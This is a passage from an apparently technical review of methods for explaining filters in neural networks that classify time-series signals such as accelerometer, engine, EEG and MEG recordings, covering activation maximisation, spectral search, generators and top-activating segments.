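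With clipping, the search optimises for a small, smooth signal that makes as many positions as possible respond at about the threshold, rather than for the strongest response. This is arguably a better way to study a filter, since the resulting signal is more likely to resemble the data the network was trained on. But it can't show whether a stronger or sharper version of the pattern would produce a stronger response.

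The threshold also depends on the distribution of activations. Yoshimura assumes that they follow one side of a normal distribution, in which case about 95% of them are below *t*. Suppose instead that a filter responds strongly to one rare movement, so that 98% of its non-zero activations are 1 and the other 2% are 10. The mean is 1.18 and the standard deviation 1.26, so *t* is 3.7. The search gains nothing from activations above 3.7, so it may return a signal unlike the rare movement. Yoshimura acknowledges that the method may not work for distributions with several peaks, and suggests using the 99th percentile, which is 10 in this example, for filters that respond only to very special signals.

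### Distance to real movements

To test the remedies, Yoshimura measured how far each preferred input was from the recorded data. The calculation first cuts the preferred input down to the stretch, equal in length to the filter's receptive field, with the highest total activation. It then slides this stretch along a training window and computes the mean squared difference at every position. The smallest value is the distance to that window.

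For example, let the stretch be (0, 1, 0) and the window (0, 0.5, 1.5, 0). The mean squared difference is 0.83 at the first position and 0.17 at the second, so the distance is the smaller value, 0.17. Yoshimura averaged the distances to the closest 1% of training windows, then averaged over the filters in a layer. The second average excluded filters whose signals exceeded 10 G, which counted as failures. The largest acceleration in either dataset was 9.57 G.

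The table gives the distances in G², with the number of failed filters out of 64 in brackets. All values are averages over five networks trained from different random starts. The amplitude penalty works like the extreme activation penalty, but applies to samples beyond 1.5 G.

| Method | DSADS, layer 1 | DSADS, layer 2 | DSADS, layer 3 | MHEALTH, layer 1 | MHEALTH, layer 2 | MHEALTH, layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
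| Low-pass filter | none left (64) | 3.24 (35.2) | 1.53 (36.8) | none left (64) | 3.36 (36.0) | 2.25 (37.0) |
| Norm and total variation | 9.96 (2.4) | 4.88 (1.6) | 1.44 (24.6) | 7.84 | 7.92 (1.8) | 2.29 (11.2) |
| The same, with amplitude penalty | 8.06 (1.8) | 3.84 (1.4) | 1.62 (22.8) | 6.44 | 7.20 (1.4) | 2.67 (10.2) |
| The same, with extreme activation penalty | 6.64 (0.6) | 3.21 (1.4) | 2.01 (22.2) | 5.87 | 7.29 (0.4) | 3.28 (9.4) |
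| The same, with activation clipping | 0.52 | 0.24 | 0.38 | 1.04 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| The same, with both | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 1.02 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Clipping accounts for nearly all of the improvement. It eliminated the failures and cut the distances to at most a quarter, and in some cases a twentieth or less, of what they were with the norm and total variation alone. Adding the penalty to clipping reduced them by a further 2 to 15%. Without clipping, the penalty helped a little in the first two layers but seemed to make the third layer worse. That may be partly an artefact of the scoring, because the penalty stopped a few filters from failing, and their signals, which were still large, were then included in the average.

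The size of the improvement also depends on the search settings. An earlier version of the study, *行動認識ニューラルネットの理解に向けた Activation Maximizaionの活用に関する検討* (Yoshimura, Maekawa and Hara, 2020), reported a learning rate a hundred times smaller, with faster decay. Failures then occurred only in the third layer, where they affected at most about six filters on average even without clipping, compared with up to 25 in the dissertation. The ranking was similar, with both remedies together ahead of the norm and total variation, but the smaller steps limited how far the signals' amplitude could grow.

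Even the best distances aren't small. Taking their square roots gives a typical difference of 0.4 to 1.0 G per sample, on data that mostly stay within 1.5 G. Some difference is inevitable, since no two people climb a staircase in exactly the same way. The dissertation doesn't give the distance between a real window and its nearest neighbours, which would have shown how much difference to expect.

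A more basic problem is that the distance measures how realistic a signal is, not how well it explains the filter. A method that returned the same common piece of recorded data for every filter would score almost perfectly. A filter that detects a movement found in fewer than 1% of windows could score badly even if the method found its preferred input exactly. Yoshimura got similar averages with the closest 0.1%, 5% and 10% of windows, so choosing 1% made little difference overall, but an average can hide the effect on a few filters that detect rare movements.

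Checking whether the nearest recorded windows also activate the filter would be more informative. Yoshimura plotted this for a few examples. One filter's preferred input contained a downward slope, and the most similar window came from someone climbing stairs. Another had a horn-like shape, and its closest match was a window of cycling. These examples are encouraging, but Yoshimura selected the pairs by their distance, and a few plots can't show how often such matches hold. No standard test exists to settle this. Three years later, Kundu and colleagues still listed that gap as a major problem for explanations of activity recognition.

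### A map of the filters

To avoid the need to look through 192 plots one by one, Yoshimura arranged the preferred inputs on a map, following the activation atlas, a similar map for image networks. The t-SNE algorithm turns each signal of 30 numbers into a point on a plane and is designed to keep similar signals close together. The colour of each point shows the activity in the most similar training window. *Explaining and Visualizing Embeddings of One-Dimensional Convolutional Models in Human Activity Recognition* (Aquino, Costa and Costa Filho, 2023) also uses t-SNE on an accelerometer network, but it maps the output of the deepest layer before classification, which shows how the network groups recordings and not what each filter detects.

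On the DSADS map, the first-layer filters formed three clusters, mostly of slopes and flat lines. Two of the clusters differed mainly in the sign of their values. The third-layer filters were scattered across the map. Some of their signals combined a slope with jagged, fast changes, and others repeated a complex pattern. Yoshimura concludes that deeper layers extract more complex patterns, as they do in image networks. The third layer's wider receptive field probably contributes to this. A comparison with a network with random weights would show how much of the difference comes from training.

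Yoshimura then used the map to study network size, training networks with 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 filters per layer five times each on MHEALTH. Accuracy was already close to its maximum with 16 filters, and the maps may explain why. With eight filters, few points fell in the lower left, while with 16, several filters covered that region. The four-filter network was inaccurate, but its points lay near the centres of the clusters that a much larger network formed, as if it had learned one typical example of each.

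This is a plausible account of why 16 filters were enough, but the accuracy scores had already shown that 16 were enough without the map. The map would be more useful if a developer could use it to predict the right size from a single large network, before training the smaller ones. To test that, a developer would have to use the map to choose a size for a new dataset before measuring the accuracy.

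Visualisation has also been applied to transfer learning, which reuses a network trained on one dataset for a task with little data of its own. The developer has to choose which dataset to start from. *行動認識ニューラルネットワークによる特徴抽出の可視化と転移学習への応用* (Yoshimura, Maekawa and Hara, 2021) uses the group's visualisation method to recommend a source dataset, and reports that this worked in a test with six datasets. This application has a clearer test because the recommendation can be judged by the accuracy of the resulting network, even if nobody can read the signals.

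No line managers or other readers took part in the evaluation, so it is still unknown whether people can read these signals. A manager who sees a downward slope might not think of stairs, or trust the network more. The labels on the map aren't evidence that people can read the signals either, because they come from the nearest recording and not from someone's interpretation.

The short windows made all of this easier. The search had only 30 numbers to adjust, and a pattern could start at fewer positions. Position matters because t-SNE compares signals sample by sample, so the same bump shifted by a few samples can look like a different pattern. A pattern 13 samples long can start at only 18 positions in a 30-sample window, compared with 2,988 in a recording of 3,000 samples.

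## Longer signals: smoothing, spectral optimisation and brain recordings

Yoshimura's searches adjusted only 30 numbers. Recordings of engines and brains contain hundreds or thousands, and researchers who applied activation maximisation to them mostly either smoothed the signal heavily or worked with its frequencies instead of its individual samples. Much of this work explains a class output, such as "awake" in a network that classifies sleep. Only a few of the studies cover intermediate filters.

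### Aiming for a chosen activation

Schlegel and colleagues developed Sequence Dreaming, which explains a classifier's outputs rather than its internal filters. They tested it on FordA, a public dataset of car-engine recordings for anomaly detection, each 500 samples long. Their network, a ResNet with nine convolutional layers in three blocks, classified 95% of the test recordings correctly.

The search doesn't make the class score as large as possible. It minimises a loss with four terms:

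L(x) = |S(x) − S_T|² / |S_T|² + λ₁ Σ|xᵢ|^α + λ₂ Σ|xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ|^β + λ₃ · (1/(m − 1)) · Σ|xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ|

*S*(*x*) is the score of the chosen class, *S*_T is a target for that score, and *m* is the number of samples.

The score term is zero at the target and grows in both directions. With a target of 10, scores of 8 and 12 both give a penalty of 0.04, so the search isn't driven to enlarge the signal without limit. Activation clipping only removes the benefit of overshooting, whereas this term penalises it. To get a strong response, Schlegel and colleagues set the target at two or three times the average activation on the training data. They also ran a "centre" version with the target set to an activation typical of the class, which gives a prototype of the class rather than a maximum.

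The size term (λ₁) limits amplitude. With α = 6, a sample of 1 adds 1 to the sum, a sample of 2 adds 64 and a sample of 3 adds 729. The term therefore penalises large values far more than small ones, almost like a soft version of the fixed range that pixels have.

The other two terms both penalise differences between neighbouring samples. Schlegel and colleagues explain that the λ₂ term, total variation, deals with individual points and the λ₃ term with the series as a whole. But both add up the same differences, so what separates them is the exponent β and the division by length. Suppose the signal rises from 0 to 1. With β = 2, a single jump adds 1 to the total variation, while ten steps of 0.1 add only 0.1, so this term turns jumps into ramps. The λ₃ term is the same for both. With β = 1, which is also in the range they tried, the two terms differ only by a constant factor. (The published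 formula omits the absolute value in the total variation. Taken literally with β = 1, the differences would cancel, leaving only the last sample minus the first.)

The search also blurs the signal, keeps its values within set limits, and adds random noise when progress stalls. It starts from a real engine recording, so the result is an edited version of that recording, and anyone interpreting it should compare the two. For most purposes, Schlegel and colleagues recommend starting from the recording whose activation is closest to the dataset's average.

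Schlegel and colleagues chose the settings with a grid search over combinations of the number of steps (5 to 100), the learning rate (0.01 to 10), the exponents, the penalty weights and the width of the blur. They found the results very sensitive to these choices, especially to the penalty weights.

Judging by eye, they found the Sequence Dreaming signals convincing and clearly different between the two classes. For one class, the centre and maximum versions looked much alike. Removing the loss terms and using only smoothing and similar steps worked badly. Using the loss without either the λ₃ term or the extra steps gave somewhat noisy signals.

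### Typical activations from untypical signals

Schlegel and colleagues also measured how unusual each synthetic signal was, using the Mahalanobis distance. This is the distance from the average of a dataset, adjusted for how much the data vary in each direction:

d(x) = √[ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) ]

Here μ is the average and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how much each variable varies and which variables rise and fall together. Suppose two neighbouring samples each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are the same straight-line distance from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.0 and 4.5, because neighbouring samples in these data almost never differ by as much as 2.

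The researchers first applied the measure to the activations, comparing those that each synthetic signal produced with those of the training recordings:

| Distance of the activations | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training recordings, nearest to furthest | 0.11 to 5.18 | 0.10 to 4.61 |
| Spectral method of Ellis and colleagues | 1.36 | 1.38 |
| Smoothing without the loss terms | 13.86 | 137.74 |
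| Loss terms without the additions | 3.92 | 3.54 |
| Sequence Dreaming, centre | 1.63 | 1.32 |
| Sequence Dreaming, maximum | 8.41 | 3.53 |

By this test, most of the signals look ordinary. The maximum version lies beyond every training recording for class 0, which Schlegel and colleagues intended, but well within their range for class 1. The result changes completely when the distance compares the signals themselves:

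| Distance of the signal | Class 0 | Class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Furthest training recording | 55.5 | 33.9 |
| Spectral method of Ellis and colleagues | 23,842 | 54.3 |
| Smoothing without the loss terms | 653 million | 74.9 million |
| Loss terms without the additions | 18.4 million | 7.97 million |
| Sequence Dreaming, centre | 124 million | 56.5 million |

So a signal can produce typical activations even if it is nothing like an engine recording. The activations in this comparison appear to be the scores of the two classes, and two numbers can't determine a signal's 500 samples. A vast number of signals give the same pair of scores, and the search stops at whichever one it reaches.

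A tiny difference can produce a distance as large as 124 million, because the measure divides by how much the data vary and so becomes huge in any direction in which they hardly vary. Such a distance therefore doesn't mean that the signal is millions of times stranger than the strangest recording. Suppose, as is common with benchmark data, that every training signal has a mean of exactly zero, apart from rounding errors. If those errors leave a spread of one billionth in that direction, a synthetic signal that is too high by just 0.01 throughout gets a distance of about 220 million. Nobody would notice the offset on a plot, and the network might not respond to it. The large distances show that the synthetic signals break some regularity that the training signals share, but they don't show which one or whether it matters.

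Schlegel and colleagues themselves doubt that the distance suits raw signals. They also suggest that the result means the network has learned more abstract patterns than those visible in the recordings, or has memorised some values. The evidence doesn't favour either explanation over the simpler one that the search moved in directions the training data never constrained. Running the same search on a network with random weights would help to distinguish the simpler explanation from the other two.

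For intermediate filters, a normal activation is weak evidence that a signal is realistic, and it becomes weaker as signals get longer. Yoshimura also limited the activations, but separately measured how close the signals were to recorded movements. A stricter check would compare the responses in several earlier layers, as Geirhos and colleagues did with images. This would use many more numbers than two class scores, and it would ignore differences that don't affect the network.

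### Changing the spectrum instead of the samples

The spectral method in the tables dates from 2021. Ellis and colleagues developed it for a convolutional network that assigns sleep stages to EEG, and it also explains only class outputs. They developed it because many explanations of EEG networks score the importance of each frequency band. Such a score may show that the delta band (0 to 4 Hz) matters for recognising deep sleep, but not whether the network responds to strong or weak delta waves. A synthetic sample can show this because researchers can compare its spectrum with those of real samples.

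According to *A Systematic Approach for Explaining Time and Frequency Features*, a later paper from the same group, the method varies a sample's spectrum until the output for the chosen stage peaks. MACO does the reverse, fixing the strengths of the frequencies and searching over their phases.

The synthetic samples had spectral patterns that sleep researchers already associate with each stage. However, the "Awake" samples suggested that the classifier may have relied on traces of eye and body movement rather than brain activity. People move and blink more when they are awake, so the network could score well this way, but it might fail on someone who lies awake without moving, as people with insomnia often do. The spectra don't prove that the network depends on these movement artefacts. A direct test would be to remove them from real recordings and check whether the predictions change.

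The 2021 study also found that methods working on individual samples did not extend well to EEG. Searching over the spectrum helps because one adjustment can change the entire recording coherently. In 30 seconds of EEG sampled at 100 Hz, raising the strength of the 10 Hz component adds a wave of 300 cycles. A search over individual samples would have to coordinate 3,000 changes to do the same.

That coherence is also the method's main weakness, because some of the patterns that define sleep stages are brief. A sleep spindle, for example, is a burst of waves at around 12 Hz that can last as little as half a second. A burst that short spreads over about 4 Hz, and a 30-second recording has 30 separate frequencies per hertz, so about 120 components have to combine with the right phases to produce it. A search that raises or lowers their strengths can't directly place a burst at one moment. It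 tends to produce a rhythm that runs through the recording, or to strengthen bursts already in the starting sample.

This fits the complaint by Schlegel and colleagues that the method's results are too periodic. But their own measurements don't show that periodicity is an error on the engine data. The spectral method's signals were by far the closest to the training recordings, and a running engine does produce repeating vibrations. Some of that closeness may be automatic, because rescaling the waves already in a recording preserves properties such as a mean of zero. Schlegel and colleagues also make the fair point that a network can recognise a class by structures quite unlike the ones that look natural, in which case a realistic signal would be misleading. They suggest that future work use wavelets, short waves with both a frequency and a position in time. A search over wavelets could place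 a spindle with a few adjustments.

Researchers could maximise an intermediate filter in the same way, but the plain-wave problem would remain, because changing the search method doesn't change which signal scores highest.

### Two studies of the same kind of EEG network

The clearest evidence on intermediate filters comes from two studies of what the filters respond to in convolutional networks that predict a person's sex from an EEG. Experts can't do this, but the networks can do it fairly well.

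In *Predicting sex from brain rhythms with deep learning* (2018), van Putten, Olbrich and Arns trained a network with six convolutional layers on two-second recordings from 24 electrodes. At 128 samples per second, each input has 6,144 numbers. They then synthesised a preferred input for every filter in every layer, and described the results by their power spectra instead of trying to read the waveforms.

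Truong and colleagues trained a network with almost the same arrangement of filters on other people's recordings. The two studies reached different answers:

| | Van Putten and colleagues | Truong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People in the dataset | 1,308 adults | 1,574, from a project on children's mental health |
| Correct predictions per person | 81% | 85% |
| Preferred inputs, first layer | White noise | Energy falls with frequency |
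| Preferred inputs, deeper layers | White noise in layer 2, then a peak in the beta band (12–25 Hz) | More energy in the theta and alpha bands (about 4–12 Hz) |
| Band that seems to matter most | Beta | Theta |

White noise has equal energy at all frequencies, so the result for the first two layers in the 2018 study could mean that these filters have no preferred frequency. It could also mean that the search stopped early, since most searches start from noise and one that stops early keeps much of it. The total variation penalty may explain the falling spectrum in the later study, so the difference between the first layers in the two studies may be due more to the searches than to the filters.

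The difference in the deeper layers may partly reflect real differences between the brain rhythms of children and adults. But Van Putten and colleagues had also filtered their recordings to weaken activity above 25 Hz. This gave their network less opportunity to learn from faster rhythms, so a peak just below that frequency is less surprising.

They also describe the preferred inputs as the features that best separate the sexes. This claim is too strong, because a filter can respond to beta waves that men and women share. When they checked real data, women had slightly more power than men at all frequencies, most clearly in the beta band, and a simple statistical model that used only beta power classified 70% of people correctly. This supports beta power as a useful clue, but the network scored 81%, so it must have used something else as well, and the spectra don't show what. It may have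 used the location of the activity, since the preferred inputs of the fifth and sixth layers concentrated on some electrodes more than others.

Truong and colleagues also maximised the network's two pre-softmax outputs, starting from 20 random points for each. The "male" signals had a peak at 7 to 8 Hz and the "female" signals had none. This is better evidence than the filters' spectra. The repetitions make it unlikely that the peak came from a single starting point, and since both outputs had the same regularisers, smoothing alone doesn't explain a difference between them. The real recordings of males and females also differed at 5 to 8 Hz, as well as in the alpha band.

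### What the recordings added

Truong and colleagues compared the synthetic signals with the recordings that activated the outputs most. The recording that most strongly activated the "female" output contained the drifts they attributed to eye movements, so it was weak evidence about female brain activity. To reduce the influence of such extremes, they summed each person's activations across all their samples, then averaged the spectra of the 20 people with the highest totals in each of four groups: correctly classified males, correctly classified females, misclassified males and misclassified females.

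Among people whom the network classified correctly, the sexes differed in all frequency bands, most of all near 10 Hz. The misclassified groups are more informative because the network predicted the opposite of each person's sex, so a feature that follows the prediction can't simply be a general difference between males and females. These groups differed most in the theta band and at 20 to 23 Hz. Truong and colleagues emphasise theta, but the second range lies within the fast beta activity, 20 to 25 Hz, that van Putten and colleagues singled out. The two studies may agree more than their conclusions suggest, though groups of 20 people are small.

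They also applied reverse convolution, a form of attribution that traces a filter's response to a real recording back to the input. The procedure runs the recording through the network, keeps one filter's feature map, sets the others in that layer to zero, and then works backwards. At each layer, it multiplies the responses by the filter's weights and adds the results at the positions they came from. It also puts values back where pooling found its maxima and removes negative values.

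In the worked example at the beginning, the peak filter (−1, 2, −1) produced the feature map (0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 3). Multiplying the filter by each nonzero value gives (−6, 12, −6) for the 6 and (−3, 6, −3) for the 3, each placed at its original position. Setting the negative values to zero gives the reconstruction (0, 0, 12, 0, 0, 0, 6, 0). The original signal was (0, 1, 4, 1, 0, 0, 3, 3), so the reconstruction shows roughly where the filter responded but loses the shape of the signal.

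For the filters in the EEG network, reverse convolution gave spectra in which all frequencies had similar weight, unlike those from activation maximisation. The example above suggests a possible reason. Its reconstruction consists of isolated spikes, and a single spike has equal energy at every frequency. If reverse convolution also produces isolated spikes in a deep network, it will tend to flatten the spectrum, while the total variation penalty in activation maximisation tilts it towards low frequencies. The difference between the spectra therefore doesn't show which method is more accurate.

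When Truong and colleagues passed recordings through the network, very few of the 100 filters in the last convolutional layer responded at all. Activation maximisation can't show this, and the search had synthesised inputs for the whole layer. If a filter never activates on real data, its preferred input describes a response that plays no part in the network's predictions. Checking whether a filter ever activates takes one pass through the data, so it makes sense to do this before any search.

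### A network that used timing, and signals without it

Kostas, Pang and Rudzicz (2019), in *Machine learning for MEG during speech tasks*, started their search from noise that resembled a brain recording. They used 151 sensors to record magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. Their network classified children performing a speech task as under ten or at least ten years old, with about 95% accuracy on children not in its training data.

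The search started from noise with power proportional to 1/*f* (half as much at 20 Hz as at 10 Hz), because the power of brain signals also falls as frequency rises. A penalty on the sum of squares kept the signal from growing without limit. The search ran for up to 10,000 steps, but stopped sooner if it made no progress for more than five steps.

The network combines the sensors before it analyses time, and Kostas and colleagues used this separation to run two kinds of search. The first maximised the intermediate filters that combine sensors. It produced patterns of strength across the 151 sensors, which the researchers drew as maps of the head. Many maps showed a patch near the front of the brain, in or near regions involved in language. These maps are among the more readable preferred inputs for filters in a signal network, probably because a map of the head, unlike a waveform, has named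 parts.

The second search maximised the two class outputs by changing the signals entering the layers that analyse time. The energy of the resulting signals lay mainly between 0 and 14 Hz for younger children and between 15 and 22 Hz for older children. The rhythms stayed at much the same strength throughout, whereas in real trials the recorded activity changed noticeably after the child received a cue to speak at 1.5 seconds.

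A steady rhythm could have meant that the network was classifying age from resting brain activity rather than from activity related to the task. To test this, Kostas and colleagues gave the network recordings made before the tasks began, and it classified 15 of 26 correctly. When they instead subtracted each child's average resting activity from trials of the task, it classified 23 of 26 correctly. The comparison somewhat favours the trials, because the researchers had picked ones that the network already classified correctly and with confidence. They also covered parts of the trials with noise. Covering even a small part at the moment of the cue reduced the network's score for the correct class, while covering a similarly small part at the ends had no effect.

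So the network depended on what happened around the cue, but the synthetic signals didn't show this. A spectrum alone would not have revealed the omission. Kostas and colleagues noticed it because they used spectrograms, which show how the spectrum changes over time, and compared the synthetic signals with real ones.

The choice of starting noise didn't guarantee a realistic result either. Unlike a penalty, a starting point doesn't constrain the search after it begins, and the researchers saw strangely distributed high-frequency activity in the final signals. They propose penalising any departure from the 1/*f* spectrum throughout the search. That would make the signals look more like brain recordings, but it would also suppress any real preference for a narrow band. The same objection applies to MACO.

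Readability improves further when the input isn't a raw signal. In 2018, Angrick, Herff and colleagues, in *Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks for Speech Regression from Electrocorticography*, used recordings from electrodes on the surface of the brain to reconstruct what three people were saying. The network received only the strength of fast activity (70 to 170 Hz) at each electrode in nine consecutive 50-millisecond intervals, a total of between 144 and 612 numbers. The network has no classes to maximise, so the researchers searched for one input whose predicted sound was closest to average speech and another whose predicted sound was closest to silence.

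In one participant, the two inputs differed most in the brain area that controls the facial muscles. In another, they differed most in areas that process sound, including the speaker's own voice. Comparing the inputs was a sensible way to check that the network relied on plausible brain activity, and anyone with a brain atlas can interpret the result. The comparison explains the network's outputs but not its filters, and it was possible because the researchers had chosen in advance which frequencies to keep.

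### Generators as a model of realistic signals

The penalties and starting points in these studies are rough substitutes for a model of what real signals look like. For images, a trained generator did better. Truong and colleagues proposed the same for EEG but did not try it. They suggested a generative adversarial network, in which a generator learns to produce samples that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The generator would itself constrain the search, which could return only signals it had learned to produce, although Truong and colleagues expected it to impose no prior constraints.

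Suitable generators for signals now exist. *Detecting Diffusion-Generated Time Series Under Generator Shift* (2026) notes that most of the leading diffusion models for time series work directly on the samples, without compressing the signal into a code. Methods that search over a compact code, as Nguyen and colleagues did for images, therefore don't carry over directly. EnergyDPS fits better because it adjusts the sample itself. For a filter with activation *f*(*x*), it would weight the generator's distribution of real signals by exp(β *f*(*x*)). The search should not return an engine recording with an impossible mean, or an EEG of enormous amplitude, unless the gain in activation outweighed the signal's improbability.

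Whether it would also return the right signal depends on what the generator has learned. *K-ProtoDiff* (Duan, Lin and Wu) reports that existing generators for time series capture the overall pattern but often miss local ones, such as abrupt changes and anomalies, which many filters in a monitoring network should detect. According to the formula, if the generator makes a sudden jump 1,000 times rarer than it is in real data, then with β = 1 the jump has to raise the activation by an extra 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) to compensate. A filter with a weaker response to the jump would seem to respond most strongly to something smoother. *K-ProtoDiff* tries to fix the generator by guiding it with typical examples of such local patterns, which might make it a better choice for this purpose.

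Staying close to a real recording doesn't remove the problem either. *ExECG* (2026), a framework for explaining networks that read ECGs, includes a method that alters a recording until the network's prediction changes. In one example, the alterations raised the predicted probability of atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm, from 0.05% to 77%. Some of the changes were clinically relevant, but the altered recording may also contain irregular waveforms unrelated to the disorder, and a cardiologist would have to work out which changes had raised the probability. For a class output like this one, medical knowledge at least indicates what to expect, but nobody has such a description for an intermediate filter.

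A generator makes it easy to run a useful control, because setting β = 0 in the formula returns ordinary signals unrelated to the filter. An analyst can compare a set of these with the signals generated for the filter, keeping the generator and all other settings the same. Any feature that appears equally often in both sets, such as a 10 Hz rhythm in EEG, comes from the generator.

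## Explaining filters with recorded segments and attribution maps

An analyst can search recorded data for a filter's top-activating segments, the stretches to which it responds most strongly, instead of synthesising an input. These segments are sure to be realistic because a sensor recorded them. For images, photographs chosen this way helped people predict a unit's behaviour better than synthetic pictures did, though that result may not carry over to signals.

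### From a feature map to a segment

The analyst runs the recordings through the network, stores the filter's feature map for each one, and looks for the highest peaks. Neighbouring positions share most of their samples, so only the highest position in each neighbourhood is worth keeping. Limiting the number of peaks per recording stops one unusual person or machine from supplying all of them.

The next step is to find the samples that produced each peak. Let *R* be the receptive field and *P* the product of the strides, including those of any pooling layers. If positions and samples are counted from zero and there is no padding, position *i* of the feature map depends on samples *iP* to *iP* + *R* − 1. The earlier unit with a receptive field of 15 samples and two strides of 2 has *P* = 4, so a peak at position 10 comes from samples 40 to 54. Padding at the start of the signal shifts this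 range earlier.

The segments may still need aligning. If a pooling layer keeps the largest of four neighbouring responses, its output doesn't depend on which of the four was largest, so the pattern can appear at slightly different positions in different segments. Sliding each segment until it best matches a reference segment corrects for this.

The last step is to average the segments, but only within clusters of similar ones. If half of a filter's segments are (0, 2, 0) and the other half are (0, −2, 0), their overall average is a flat line, which resembles neither group. The standard deviation, (0, 2, 0), shows that the middle sample varies a lot, but only clustering shows that the filter responds to both bumps and dips.

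The segments with the strongest activations are also a biased sample, because large signals tend to produce large activations. The peak filter from earlier scored 6 on (1, 4, 1) and 30 on the poorly matched step (0, 30, 30). Dividing each score by the size of its segment (the square root of the summed squares) gives 1.41 and 0.71, which reverses the order. But this correction can mislead, because some filters detect amplitude as well as shape.

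A safer approach is to look at segments from several ranges of activation, such as the top 0.1%, the rest of the top 5%, and the middle of the non-zero values. Moderate activations can affect the network's output more than extreme ones. For example, if a later layer averages the feature map over time, 500 activations of 1 contribute ten times as much to the average as 5 activations of 10.

### Clustering the segments of a whole layer

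In *Interpreting Deep Temporal Neural Networks by Selective Visualization of Internally Activated Nodes* (2020), Cho, Chang and colleagues turned this procedure into a method for convolutional networks. They set a threshold for each filter that 5% of its activations exceed, and cut out the input segment in the receptive field of each activation above the threshold. They then grouped the segments from all filters in a layer into 64 clusters with a self-organising map, which arranges clusters on a grid so that neighbouring clusters are similar. For each cluster, they plotted the average segment with a band showing the variance at each time point.

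One of the datasets consists of 945-sample accelerometer recordings of eight simple hand gestures. A network with three convolutional layers classified 98.2% of the test recordings correctly. In its second layer, one filter responded mainly to a W shape that was common in one of the gestures. Another responded to both concave and convex curves, so averaging all its segments could have produced a nearly flat line. A third filter's segments fell into eight clusters close together on the grid.

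To link filters with gestures, Cho and colleagues counted how often each pattern activated a filter and how often it occurred in each class, and multiplied the counts. A high product means that the filter responds to patterns common in that class, but it doesn't show that the network uses the filter to recognise the class.

In a deeper network with nine convolutional layers, the segments grew from 15 samples in the first layer to 91 in the last. Filters in the early layers responded to sharp rises and falls, those in the middle layers to longer shapes such as a W, and those in the last layers to slow trends. On one recording, a W in the fifth layer became a U in the seventh, which Cho and colleagues attribute to the network smoothing complex patterns. Averaging could produce the same effect. Longer segments can vary more, and if the middle peak of the W falls at a different time in each one,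 it will disappear from the average. Plotting a few individual segments beside each average would help distinguish the two explanations.

Cho and colleagues also tested whether the segments contain the parts of the signal that the filters respond to. They left the selected segments of a recording untouched, altered some or all of the rest, and measured how much the filter's activations changed. The activations changed by 10 to 21% less than when no segment was protected. The difference was much smaller when compared with protecting the time points that layer-wise relevance propagation rated highest, ranging from about 6% less change to 0.4% more.

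This test favours the segments by construction. A strong activation can't change if its whole receptive field is untouched. Relevance propagation picks scattered points, so the alterations can fall inside every receptive field. The result confirms that the method cuts in the right places, but not that a filter responds to everything inside a segment.

### A sleep network that learned what experts look for

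That distinction matters when receptive fields are long. Sokolovsky, Guerrero and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning for automated feature discovery and classification of sleep stages*, trained a network on 150-second recordings with two EEG channels and one channel of eye movements. Each filter in the early layers is 100 samples wide, or one second. The receptive field grows to 595 samples, about six seconds, by the sixth layer and covers most of the recording in the deepest layers. A six-second segment could contain a half-second sleep spindle and a lot of other activity.

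The researchers had first tried activation maximisation. It needed a regulariser to suppress unnatural high frequencies, and they abandoned the method because they found no objective way to set the regulariser's strength. Plotting the network's responses to randomly chosen recordings didn't help much either, since the responses to different sleep stages mostly looked alike.

The method that worked was to remove a short piece of a recording, measure how much a filter's activation changed, and repeat this along the whole recording. The activation of one filter in layer 14 depended most on a stretch of large, rapid eye movements, which are typical of REM sleep. In layer 13, one filter's activation depended most on slow waves, a sign of deep sleep, and another's on a sleep spindle. Human experts use all three patterns to score sleep.

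Sokolovsky and colleagues then tested the filters on short synthetic bursts of sine waves. The spindle filter responded most strongly at 11 to 16 Hz, as expected, but also strongly to slow waves. This would have been hard to establish from real recordings alone, because spindles and slow waves often occur together in stage 2 sleep. A slow wave in a top-activating segment might have been part of what the filter detects, or it might only have occurred near a spindle.

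This is good evidence that a deep filter in a signal network can correspond to something experts can name. But the paper describes only three such filters, so it doesn't show how common they are. The network also learned from labels that experts had assigned using these same patterns, which made the match more likely. Networks that predict engine faults or a person's sex don't learn from labels assigned this way.

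Recordings also contain artefacts, which are often large and so tend to appear among the top-activating segments, like the recording with eye-movement drifts that Truong and colleagues found. Discarding such segments as bad data can be a mistake, because the network may depend on them. *Explainable AI Insights Into EEG Classification and Its Alignment to Neural Correlates* cites work by Brunner and colleagues on a popular type of brain-computer interface. The interface was supposed to detect attention regardless of where the user was looking, but it relied substantially on eye movements. If a filter responds strongly to artefacts, the analyst should check whether it also responds to clean segments.

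### Comparing filters with one another

A layer can have hundreds of filters, so reading every filter's segments takes time. Siddiqui and colleagues' toolkit groups filters with similar feature maps, so an analyst can inspect one from each group. It compares feature maps with dynamic time warping, which stretches and compresses two sequences in time to find their best match. For example, the feature maps (0, 6, 0, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 6, 0) have a distance of zero because warping lines up the two 6s.

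The warping makes sense for two filters that respond at the start and the end of the same bump, but it can also group filters that detect opposite things. If a recording contains a bump followed by a dip, a bump detector and a dip detector could produce the two feature maps above. Comparing their top-activating segments would reveal the difference.

The toolkit's influence score passed a simple test on the network that forecasts internet traffic. Removing the highest-scoring filter from the third layer raised the mean squared error from 0.0016 to 0.13. Removing the lowest-scoring filter from any layer raised the error by at most 0.05%.

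The toolkit also marks the input samples that affect each filter. In the traffic network, most filters depended more on the traffic itself than on its rate of change. Yet the earlier search for an input that produces a chosen forecast mainly altered the rate of change. An adversarial attack limited to small changes did the same, so the search's distance from real data doesn't seem to explain the result. Siddiqui and colleagues also warn that the marks are unstable because gradients are noisy, so a single map isn't enough to determine which channel matters.

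### How attribution maps work on signals

A saliency map gives each sample *x*ₜ the importance |∂*f*/∂*x*ₜ|, which measures how much the output *f* would change for a small change in that sample. When the map is used to explain a filter rather than a prediction, *f* is the filter's activation.

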